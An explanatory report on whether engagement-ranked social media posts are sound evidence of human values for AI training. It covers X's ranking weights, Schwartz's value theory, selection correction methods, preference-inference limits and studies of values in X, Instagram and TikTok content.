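# Engagement-Selected Media as Evidence of Human Values for AI Training

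## How feeds choose content and how values are measured

Social media platforms such as X, TikTok and YouTube show each user a feed of posts or videos, which software called a recommender system picks and orders for that person. These systems often choose content without the user typing a query, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) explains. Large platforms order their feeds mainly by engagement, meaning recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and watch time. AI developers train and test their models partly on what people post on these platforms.

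A model that learned about people only from the most successful posts on a platform that ranks posts by engagement would learn nothing about a woman who spends her evenings looking after her father and never posts about it. It would count angry and admiring replies as the same kind of success, and it might treat whatever wins attention from strangers as what people care about most. A common guess is that feeds favour excitement, pleasure and personal success, so the model would represent people as more thrill-seeking, self-indulgent and ambitious than they are. Testing that guess requires knowing how a feed picks posts and having a measure of values that works for both people and posts.

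### From inventory to feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than most platforms, so it is a convenient example. According to the documentation for its May release (X, 2026), the system first gathers an inventory, the set of posts it can choose from for one user. Some come from accounts the user follows. A retrieval model finds others from strangers by matching posts to the user's past behaviour. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and the like.

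Next, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) estimates how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions on each post. The May documentation names fifteen, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The system sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

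The working weights became public on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Those three weights make it easy to score an invented post, such as a photo of a school choir, and compare it with another, such as a complaint about cyclists.

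| Action | Weight | Choir: probability | Choir: points | Cyclists: probability | Cyclists: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 3% | 0.1500 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 | 0.03% | −0.0702 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0766** | | **0.0998** |

The complaint ranks first, although this user is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it. If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 1 and nothing else changes, the choir scores 0.0366 and the complaint −0.0202, so the choir ranks first. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the order changes only because of the reply weight, which is set in a configuration file.

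The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of past actions. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and it would barely affect the sum without a very large weight. JOPR gives this as the reason it is wrong to claim, as people did after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5).

According to JOPR, the system then adjusts the summed scores: a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, posts from strangers keep 75%, and a further step penalises posts that are too similar to one another. Of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after ranking and about 35 are shown to the user. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a commentary by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, reports that platforms in general also use user surveys, moderation models and signals that demote some content. "Engagement-based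 ranking" is therefore shorthand for a system that ranks mainly, but not only, by predicted engagement.

Platforms also change the weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* pointed out after an earlier release in 2023. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of the December 2026 code, puts the weight on a predicted "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August, and the weight on a like at 0.708. Feeds that researchers collected in August and December therefore came from different formulas, so a finding about "the algorithm" needs a date.

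None of the terms in the formula refers to a human value. The weights show that a post ranks higher if it is likely to draw a reply, but not which posts are likely to do so. The transformer has learned that from millions of past interactions. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, raises a similar doubt about how much the published code can clarify. Finding out which values reach the top of a feed requires examining the posts themselves.

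### Nineteen values on a circle

Stray and colleagues define values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition is reasonable but hard to measure, and researchers who study feeds use a more exact scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In 1992 he defined basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He originally listed ten values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided the same range of values into nineteen.

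The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so one act can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying authority, for instance, fits both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. The circle is a continuum, so the boundaries between the nineteen values or four groups are partly a matter of convenience. The table lists the values in order around the circle, so the last row and the first are also neighbours.

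| Place on the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction of thought; self-direction of action; stimulation (excitement, novelty and change) |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure and sensuous gratification) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success according to social standards); dominance (control over people); resources (control of material and social resources) |
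| Between self-enhancement and conservation | Face (keeping one's public image and avoiding humiliation) |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting or harming others) |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring (devotion to one's own group); dependability; universal concern (equality and justice for all); protection of nature; tolerance |

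The values are also divided by whose outcomes they concern. Nine have a personal focus and concern outcomes for the person who holds them: stimulation, hedonism, achievement, dominance, resources, face, personal security and the two kinds of self-direction. The other ten have a social focus and concern outcomes for other people or for institutions. The conservation group includes values of both kinds, such as personal security and societal security.

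Stimulation, hedonism and achievement, the three values in the common guess about feeds, sit next to each other on the personal side of the circle, so the guess is about a single arc. The Stanford HAI commentary makes a similar claim, that the signals behind feeds centre on individual values such as enjoyment and stimulation, and Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, write that engagement "may prioritize specific individualistic values". The commentary bases its claim on what the signals record and does not measure the values in any posts.

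That argument can also confuse a viewer's wish for stimulation with the values expressed in the posts that satisfy it. A post by someone frightened of burglaries is gripping to read, but the value it expresses is security. A video of a soldier surprising his mother gives pleasure and expresses caring. A platform could therefore cater to hedonism with content that expresses very little of it, and a model trained on that content would be exposed to the caring and the fear.

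A smaller problem is that the borders between the groups are not always clear. Schwartz and colleagues put hedonism between two groups because it shares elements of both, though in about two thirds of earlier samples it fell closer to openness to change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues count it under openness. They list humility under conservation in their description of the values but give it as an example of self-transcendence in their results. Group totals from different studies may therefore combine different values, so comparing single values is safer where a study reports them.

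### Scoring people and scoring posts

Schwartz and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of 57 short portraits, three for each of nineteen values. Each portrait describes someone's goals or wishes, and respondents rate how much that person resembles them, in one version on six steps from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The researchers infer people's values from these ratings instead of asking people to name them. They tried the questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries, and statistical tests supported treating the nineteen values as distinct. All fifteen samples were convenience samples, and nearly two thirds of the respondents were university students. The samples were adequate for checking the structure of the theory, but they cannot be used to estimate how much any country's population cares about each value.

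Measuring values in posts requires a different instrument. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o, definitions of the nineteen values and two worked examples, and had it score every post on each value from 0 to 6. A 6 means the post strongly reflects the value, and a 0 means the value is absent or the post contradicts it. Such scores measure support for a value but don't distinguish opposition from absence. For example, a post mocking churchgoers and a post about a used car can both get 0 for tradition.

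To check the scores, the team used 4,562 posts, each already labelled by at least four people. The model's score differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while a single human rater differed from the consensus of the others by 1.07. The model is therefore as good as a typical rater by this measure, though an average error of about one point on a seven-step scale is large for any single post. The model did worse than the human raters on three of the nineteen values: stimulation, hedonism and achievement. The gap was at most 0.21 points, which is too small to discredit the method. But the common guess is about these same three values, and small differences in them between feeds deserve some suspicion.

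### Prevalence, amplification and uptake

Claims about the values in social media are usually about prevalence, amplification or uptake, and people often confuse the three. Prevalence is how often, or how strongly, a body of content expresses a value. Amplification is how much the ranking raises or lowers a kind of content relative to a baseline. Uptake is what a model learns from the content in training.

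Take an invented inventory of 1,000 posts, from which a ranking picks 50.

| Value | Posts in the inventory | Posts in the feed | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 300 (30%) | 15 (30%) | None |
| Caring | 100 (10%) | 2 (4%) | Down by more than half |
| Tradition | 20 (2%) | 3 (6%) | Tripled |

The algorithm has amplified tradition in this feed, but not achievement. Someone scrolling through the feed would think the algorithm favors achievement, and might hardly notice tradition. How common a value is in a feed and how much the algorithm amplifies it both matter, and measuring one does not replace measuring the other.

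Amplification also depends on the baseline. A study of 715 X users, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), compared the algorithmic "For You" feed with the "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user has chosen. The "Following" feed is a sensible baseline, but past recommendations may have influenced whom people follow. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues drew their inventory from the "For You" feed and note that the platform had already filtered it for engagement. More fundamentally, Stray and colleagues warn that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from what users create and share. If writers learn that quarrels get replies and start more of them, the inventory will also contain more quarrels, so comparing the feed with the inventory won't show the increase.

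Uptake is a separate matter and depends on how developers build models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Developers sometimes add continual pretraining, which is more training of the same kind on new data. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's behaviour through examples and feedback. The feedback often comes from a reward model, which developers train to score outputs and then use to guide another model's training.

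Popular content can become training material, as text from Reddit and video from YouTube have. Its effect on the model depends on how common it is in the collected data. A developer who copies every post on a site gets close to the full inventory, and the site's ranking affects the model only by influencing what people wrote. If the developer keeps only posts with many upvotes, the training data is itself selected by engagement.

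Engagement can also act as a reward signal. A reward model trained on upvotes to predict which of two answers people prefer will reward whatever makes people upvote, including wit, agreement and good timing. This can happen even on a site with no algorithmic feed.

Researchers can also use social media as a test standard, by checking whether a model's judgements match those of a forum's users. The test does not change the model unless developers then train it to score better, but it affects what people believe about the model. A low score may mean that the model has poor judgement or that the forum's voters differ from other people.

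## What engagement can and cannot reveal about values in theory

Inferring human values from a feed requires two inferences. The first is from the selected posts to everything people posted, which can sometimes be calculated. The second is from what people do on a platform to what they care about, which requires assumptions that no amount of behavioural data can supply.

### The arithmetic of selection

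Suppose every post belongs to one kind, such as "mainly expresses caring". Let p(k) be the share of kind k among all posts, and s(k) the chance that the platform selects a post of that kind. The share of kind v among the selected posts is then

p(v)s(v) / Σ p(k)s(k)

where the sum runs over all kinds. The top is the fraction of all posts that are of kind v and make it through selection, and the bottom is the fraction that make it through at all. Here is the calculation for 100,000 invented posts.

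| Kind | All posts | Selection rate | Selected posts | Share of selected posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 30,000 (30%) | 0.5% | 150 | 14% |
| Hedonism | 20,000 (20%) | 2% | 400 | 38% |
| Neither | 50,000 (50%) | 1% | 500 | 48% |

Selection changes the mix from three caring posts for every two hedonistic ones to three for every eight. The shares depend only on the ratios between the selection rates, so they would stay the same if the platform selected ten times as many posts of every kind.

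Selection often happens in several steps, and the rates multiply. A post enters a training set only if someone writes it, the platform shows it and a developer keeps it. Suppose people are half as likely to write about caring as about pleasure, and the platform's ranking is a quarter as likely to show the posts about caring. If developers keep both kinds equally often, posts about caring enter the training set at an eighth of the rate of posts about pleasure. Audits of X measure only the ranking step.

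### Working back to the original mix

Anyone who knows the selection rates can recover the original number of posts of each kind by dividing the number selected by the rate. In the example, 150 / 0.005 gives 30,000 caring posts, 400 / 0.02 gives 20,000 hedonistic ones and 500 / 0.01 gives the other 50,000. Each selected caring post therefore counts as 200 posts and each selected hedonistic one as 50. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting and also use it in survey sampling.

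Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied it to film ratings, which are lopsided because people mostly watch and rate films they like. They started with a dataset in which they knew every rating, hid about 95% of the ratings in a pattern that mimicked real data, and compared ways of estimating the error of a set of predictions from the ratings still visible. One set mistook some one-star ratings for five stars and had a true average error of 0.102 stars. Another mistook some four-star ratings for five stars and had a true average error of 0.026. A plain average over the visible ratings put the errors at 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. The weighted average gave 0.102 and 0.026, which matched the true errors.

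The weights were right because the researchers had set the hiding probabilities themselves. A platform that controls what it shows can also record its selection rates. When users decide what to watch and rate, someone has to estimate those selection rates, and outsiders studying a feed have to estimate nearly everything. If the selection rates are unknown, the 1,050 selected posts in the example could have come from any original mix that contains some of each kind. An analyst who assumed a 1% selection rate for hedonistic posts would infer that there were originally 40,000 of them, a third of the total instead of a fifth.

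*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) makes explicit that calculating the rate is circular, because the rate is the observed count divided by the true count, which nobody has. Researchers therefore model the rates from whatever they can observe. According to *PUID* (2026), the standard corrections fail when hidden factors affect both what people see and how they respond (unobserved confounders). Suppose that funny posts spread fast, that hedonistic posts are funny more often than others, and that nobody has recorded which posts are funny. Rates estimated from topic and length would then leave hedonism over-represented.

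A selection rate of zero is worse than a low one, because there is nothing to reweight. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that learning from data with such gaps "can fail catastrophically". A woman who looks after her father and never posts about it has a selection rate of zero. Other people's posts can substitute for the missing data only if we assume that she resembles the people who wrote them.

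Very low selection rates are nearly as bad. If 10,000 posts about tradition each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, then about nine times in ten none of them is selected and the estimate is zero. When one is selected, it counts as 100,000 posts, ten times the true number. The estimate is correct on average, but too far off to be useful in any single case. Schnabel and colleagues describe a normalised version that often varies less but has a small bias.

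### When creators respond to the ranking

The formula treats the original mix as fixed, but creators adapt to what succeeds, like the writers who start quarrels to get replies. Suppose creators write 10,000 more hedonistic posts and 10,000 fewer caring ones. The mix is now 20% caring, 30% hedonism and 50% neither. At the old selection rates, hedonism makes up half of the selected posts and caring 8%. Inverse weighting still correctly returns 20%, 30% and 50%, but the ranking has already changed those shares, and weighting cannot recover the posts that creators would have written without it.

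Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game. Each creator chooses how much effort to put into quality, which users like, and into gaming tricks such as clickbait, which they dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement score, provided the user would rather view it than leave. At equilibrium, when no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, users are sometimes worse off than they would be with random recommendations. Higher-quality posts also tend to contain more tricks, and the paper reports the same correlation in Twitter data. A researcher who kept only high-quality popular posts to filter out the effect of the ranking could therefore end up with more tricks.

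*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports a field experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users, in which the platform showed some users' posts more often for two weeks. Extra engagement led people to post more on average, though most responded weakly. One additional engagement added about 8.4 seconds to the average user's time on the platform, but more than two minutes for each of the most responsive 1%. The experiment measured how much people posted, not which values they expressed. Changes in volume alone can still shift the mix of values expressed on a platform, if the people whose posts win engagement go on to post more than everyone else.

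There is less evidence that creators change what they say. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) cites earlier research in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative content and adjusted their posts accordingly.

### More engagement with less benefit

Even a complete record of every post and click would not be enough to determine what people value, because people sometimes do things they would rather not. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, but the guest may hope someone moves it out of reach.

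In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may take over. Four quantities determine what happens:

- b is the average benefit of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
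- w is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- m is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains b − w per item. The user then stays for another m/(1 − m) items on average because of the impulsive self, and loses w on each. So, for a user who opens the app:

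expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

expected net benefit = (b − w)/(1 − q) − mw/(1 − m)

The table works this out for invented feeds with b = 1.6 and w = 1.

| Feed | q | m | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
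| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of eight items. One leaves the user much better off and the other gives no benefit, but a platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until the user abruptly quits, or goes "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement is exactly the level at which the user gains nothing.

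Engagement can still be useful evidence of what users value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much benefit as possible. Both conditions matter, because engagement can mislead even when users don't act on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may hold someone's attention for an hour when a short one would have solved the problem. Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable on reflection.

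Both the impulsive and the reflective self can seek pleasure or act on moral concern. A tired parent may decide on reflection to watch an hour of comedy, and another person may be unable to stop reading about an injustice. The model therefore gives no reason to expect engagement to favour pleasure over, say, universal concern. It does give a reason to doubt that people would choose the most-watched content on reflection. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) supports that doubt with an experiment in which articles matched to people's ideal preferences drew fewer clicks (40% against 52%) but left readers feeling better off.

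### One behaviour, many possible preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is a reasonable choice, but the session data are also consistent with other choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One formal model represents a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes the person's good reasoning as well as their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour no matter what the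 person wants.

A man who watches political quarrels for an hour every night may like quarrels and choose well, dislike them and reliably choose what he likes least, or have no preference and watch out of habit. Each explanation can predict every video he will ever watch, so observing him for another year won't show which is right. The ambiguity remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, which assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. An AI system that acts on a guess about his preferences also takes a large risk, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

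We can't distinguish a man's values from their exact opposite by preferring the simplest explanation, even if the explanation that he dislikes quarrels and chooses perversely seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing the sign of both adds very little code, so that explanation is about as simple as the one in which he likes quarrels and chooses well.

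They also argue that the simplest explanations include useless ones, such as that a person always wants to do exactly what he does. A realistic account has to be longer because it must describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture with informal support, and the results assume a "reasonable" programming language. The problem of reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture.

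People regularly work out each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. On this view, people can know each other's preferences, but part of that knowledge must come from a source other than behaviour.

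Any of several assumptions would let us infer people's values from their behaviour. The strongest is that people always choose what is best for them, in which case choices across enough different situations reveal their preferences up to a harmless change of scale. A weaker assumption is noisy rationality, under which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone picks a video about a rescued dog over a prank video 73% of the time, the dog video is worth about one unit more to them, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Armstrong and Mindermann consider even this assumption too strong, because human errors are systematic. For example, under noisy rationality, a person who compulsively opens an app fifty times a day would appear to want it very much.

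Researchers can instead assume a particular error, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its size along with the preferences. This works if they pick the right error. Knowing how a person reasons can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and call because her cards are strong. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but an observer who could follow her reasoning would know which one she had.

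### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. The best argument for it is that acting involves some sacrifice or risk. Someone who watches a forty-minute video gives up forty minutes, and someone who shares a post risks annoying friends. Survey respondents can say they value tolerance and serious journalism without giving up an evening to either, and they have a motive to say so, because the answer makes them look good to the researcher and to themselves. If nearly everyone claims to care deeply about others, the claim is little help in predicting who will.

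Setting behaviour aside also means that someone else decides which of a person's choices count. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should withhold dieting videos from a user who wants to see them if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder. Many people would say yes, but would feel less comfortable if the platform were overruling a taste for celebrity gossip. Platforms also collect orders of magnitude more data by observing users than by surveying them, according to Kleinberg and colleagues. Even Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference "an often acceptable approximation".

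The argument that people reveal their values through what they spend time and effort on is strong for deliberate choices but much weaker for most of what platforms record. A like takes a fraction of a second, and with autoplay, it takes effort to stop watching but none to continue. An angry reply takes more work than a friendly like, so effort shows how strongly someone feels but not whether they approve. People can also use public likes and shares to make themselves look good, just as they can with survey answers. And time or effort that people later regret spending, as when a guest regrets eating a bowl of chips, is poor evidence of what they value.

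Choices also reveal preferences only among the available options. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) points out that highly visible items appear in more recorded comparisons, so ignoring visibility means mistaking exposure for taste. A user who never likes posts about tradition may dislike them or may never have seen one. Behaviour is therefore the better evidence when a choice is deliberate and private, requires sacrifice, and is made among real alternatives, conditions that a month of volunteering meets far better than a month of scrolling.

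### Engagement as a noisy measurement

Surveys and behaviour are unreliable in different ways, so one can be used to check the other. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) agree that people reply in anger and watch out of temptation, but they still use engagement as a noisy measurement of something that can't be observed directly, and calibrate it against a signal they trust more.

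The hidden quantity, V, is whether a user values a particular item. The aim is to estimate the probability that V is true given everything the user did. The trusted signal, or anchor, was Twitter's "See less often" button. The researchers assumed that nobody presses it on something they value, and that it provides information about value whatever else the user did. They also assumed that pressing it doesn't cause the other recorded actions, and that once someone has pressed it, their earlier clicks give no further evidence of whether they valued the item.

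They applied this to three days of Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. To complete the calculation, they compared randomly sent notifications with ones an algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. They describe this step as a heuristic for a rough estimate.

The results depended heavily on the further assumption that users tend to open a notification before pressing "See less often", probably to find out what it is. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, with and without this assumption in the model. The starting probability was 0.5.

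| Action | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |

Given the same data, a click is evidence against value in one model and evidence for it in the other. The researchers had good reason to include the link, since they had seen the pattern in the data. But they also judged the models by whether the results looked sensible, for instance whether a click raised the probability of value. Their assumptions let them work around Armstrong and Mindermann's problem without eliminating it, and they state those assumptions openly enough for others to dispute.

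Milli and colleagues also recommend outside checks, such as testing whether the estimates predict users' survey answers about what they value, and whether more users complain or quit when a platform relies on the estimates. Their own evaluation covered only the relationships inside the model. They warn against choosing an anchor just because it sounds positive. People on Twitter sometimes "favorited" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

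V is also much narrower than a basic value. A user can value a notification about a football score without revealing how much he cares for his family. To calibrate engagement as evidence of basic values, researchers would need a separate measure of those values, such as questionnaire scores from the same people whose clicks they record. They could then estimate, for example, how much more likely people who share posts about caring are to rank caring highly. Any self-flattery in the questionnaire answers would bias these estimates, and a change in how the platform ranks posts could make them out of date.

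## Which values popular posts and videos express

Researchers have used language models, trained annotators and members of the public to label the values in posts selected by engagement. The results mostly show that popular content leans towards personal values such as pleasure and success. The top-ranked personal value is less consistent across the results and depends partly on who or what did the labelling.

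### The composition of X feeds

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues analysed the "For You" feeds of 47 American X users, whom they recruited in July 2025. A browser extension collected up to about 210 posts at a time, leaving out advertisements, and the team examined the twenty that X had ranked highest. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on all nineteen values. For each value, the team added up the twenty scores, giving more weight to posts near the top because users notice them more:

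value strength = Σ score / log₂(position + 1)

The first post counts in full, the second counts for 63% and the twentieth for 23%. If all twenty posts scored 6 on a value, that value's strength would be about 42. Dividing the strength by the sum of the weights, about 7, gives the weighted average score per post.

| | Value strength | Average score per post (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 8.86 | 1.3 |
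| Stimulation | 7.13 | 1.0 |
| Average of personal-focus values | 4.14 | 0.6 |
| Average of social-focus values | 1.55 | 0.2 |

Hedonism and stimulation were the two strongest values, as people commonly guess, but most posts scored 0 on any given value. A feed in which the first two posts scored 6 on hedonism and the other eighteen scored 0 would have a hedonism strength of 9.8, more than the average feed had. A typical feed is therefore more likely to contain a few strongly hedonistic posts than twenty mildly hedonistic ones.

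Even without these two, the other seven personal values average about 3.0, roughly twice the social figure. The ten social values still make up about 29% of all value expression in the feeds, so these posts would give a model trained on them plenty of examples of social values. Feeds also varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 4.31 for hedonism.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that engagement feeds "prioritize individualistic values". Their figures show that such values are prevalent, but not that ranking caused this, because the analysis has no unranked baseline. Stimulation and hedonism were also the most common values in all 212,663 posts the team collected for the experiment, including those X ranked lower. X had already selected those posts too, so these values could be most common because of an earlier stage of selection, or because people post a lot of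 jokes and novelties.

### Instagram and differences between countries

*What Does #Freedom Look Like?* (Scharlach, Trillo and colleagues, 2020) examined the top 100 Instagram posts for each of twenty widely used hashtags that name values. Nineteen of the hashtags had a distinct visual style, but these styles shared "an orientation towards the self and an emphasis on consumption". The 2021 journal version, which has the same title, describes "aestheticized consumption" as an organising principle of mainstream Instagram.

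Because the researchers chose the hashtags, their sample can't show how common each value is on Instagram. But it does show a problem with taking people's labels at face value, since a program that counted hashtags would record freedom even if the picture mostly showed someone enjoying a purchase.

The Instagram study comes from a group around the communication scholar Limor Shifman, which has studied five platforms, including YouTube, in English, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean. According to a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, affiliation and authenticity are central to digital platforms. Neither is one of Schwartz's nineteen values, though affiliation overlaps with caring and dependability.

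The group's *The expression of values on social media* argues that traditional lists of values overlook those concerned with communication itself. It proposes three general orientations (do well, do good and feel good) and four communicative ones (inform, influence, bond and express). A birthday greeting might score low on caring on the Schwartz scale, but it is clearly bonding. If much of what people do online is like this, the X figures leave out a lot of what users care about there.

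There is less evidence on how countries differ. The group's project site, Digital Values, describes a comparison of 414 "good morning" memes in English and Italian, which found "small but meaningful" differences. These memes are a narrow genre, and differences could be larger in posts about religion or politics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited only Americans, so their results may partly reflect American culture.

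### Influencers on TikTok

*The Value of Nothing* (Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed count by human annotators. The researchers asked children and adolescents which TikTok creators they followed, got more names from three chatbots, and chose 91 influencers in genres such as gaming, skincare and pranks. They sampled about ten videos from each, 885 in all. Two trained annotators independently marked each value as endorsed, absent or opposed, and a third resolved their disagreements. In one video, a gamer tries to return a tennis professional's serves and keeps missing. The annotators marked achievement as endorsed, because he is trying to succeed, and face as opposed, because he lets himself look foolish.

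The researchers also tested whether AI models could do the labelling. In their best method, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro turned each video into a written script with scenes, actions and dialogue, then labelled the values in the script. This method's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for endorsed values and 0.36 for opposed ones. Gemini did less well when it labelled the videos directly.

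The table compares how often the annotators and Gemini marked a value as endorsed. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Endorsed value | Videos, according to annotators | Videos, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 36% | 45% |
| Self-direction of action | 26% | 40% |
| Stimulation | 25% | 60% |
| Self-direction of thought | 23% | 15% |
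| Caring | 21% | 15% |
| Dominance | 19% | 20% |
| Hedonism | 17% | 70% |

Like the X feeds, these videos lean towards personal values, by the annotators' count. Six of the ten social values, including tradition, tolerance and universal concern, are each endorsed in fewer than 5% of videos. Caring is the main exception. Humility is opposed more often than any other value, in about 24% of videos, and endorsed in only 7%. The X scores don't record opposition, so they would not show this pattern.

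Achievement ranks first on TikTok and hedonism eighth, whereas hedonism ranks first on X. The platforms may really differ, but the gap could also come from sampling, because the researchers took the TikTok videos from the pages of professional influencers with young audiences rather than from users' feeds. Recommender systems may also have little to do with the emphasis on success. Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found fame prominent in television programmes for children aged nine to eleven.

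The labelling could also explain the difference. Based on Gemini's labels alone, hedonism and stimulation would appear to dominate these videos, and GPT-4o's labels rank the same two values first on X. Gemini found 93% of the videos that the annotators considered hedonistic, but they agreed with only 23% of its hedonism labels. It may have treated cheerful, entertaining videos as endorsing pleasure.

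### How much people agree about a post

Comparing a model with human annotators assumes the annotators are right, or at least that they agree. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. The researchers recruited 1,079 other people, trained them in the Schwartz values and had each one rate 30 posts. They collected 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters per post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used posts and ratings from the same dataset to check GPT-4o's labels.

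To measure how much two people agreed on a post, the researchers ranked the nineteen values by each person's scores and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means both people put the values in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
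| Average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after extra training on agreed labels | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

These numbers are low partly because the measure is strict. If two people each see one value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on seventeen of the nineteen values, but their ratings have a correlation of about −0.05. The TikTok annotators scored 0.77 for agreement, but on a coefficient that gives credit for agreeing that a value is absent. They also had only three options per value, compared with seven in Epstein's study.

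Much of the disagreement is real, though. One post was about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability in it because the player was thanking someone who had helped him, while another thought it was about his success. The same post could therefore count as evidence for or against the common guess.

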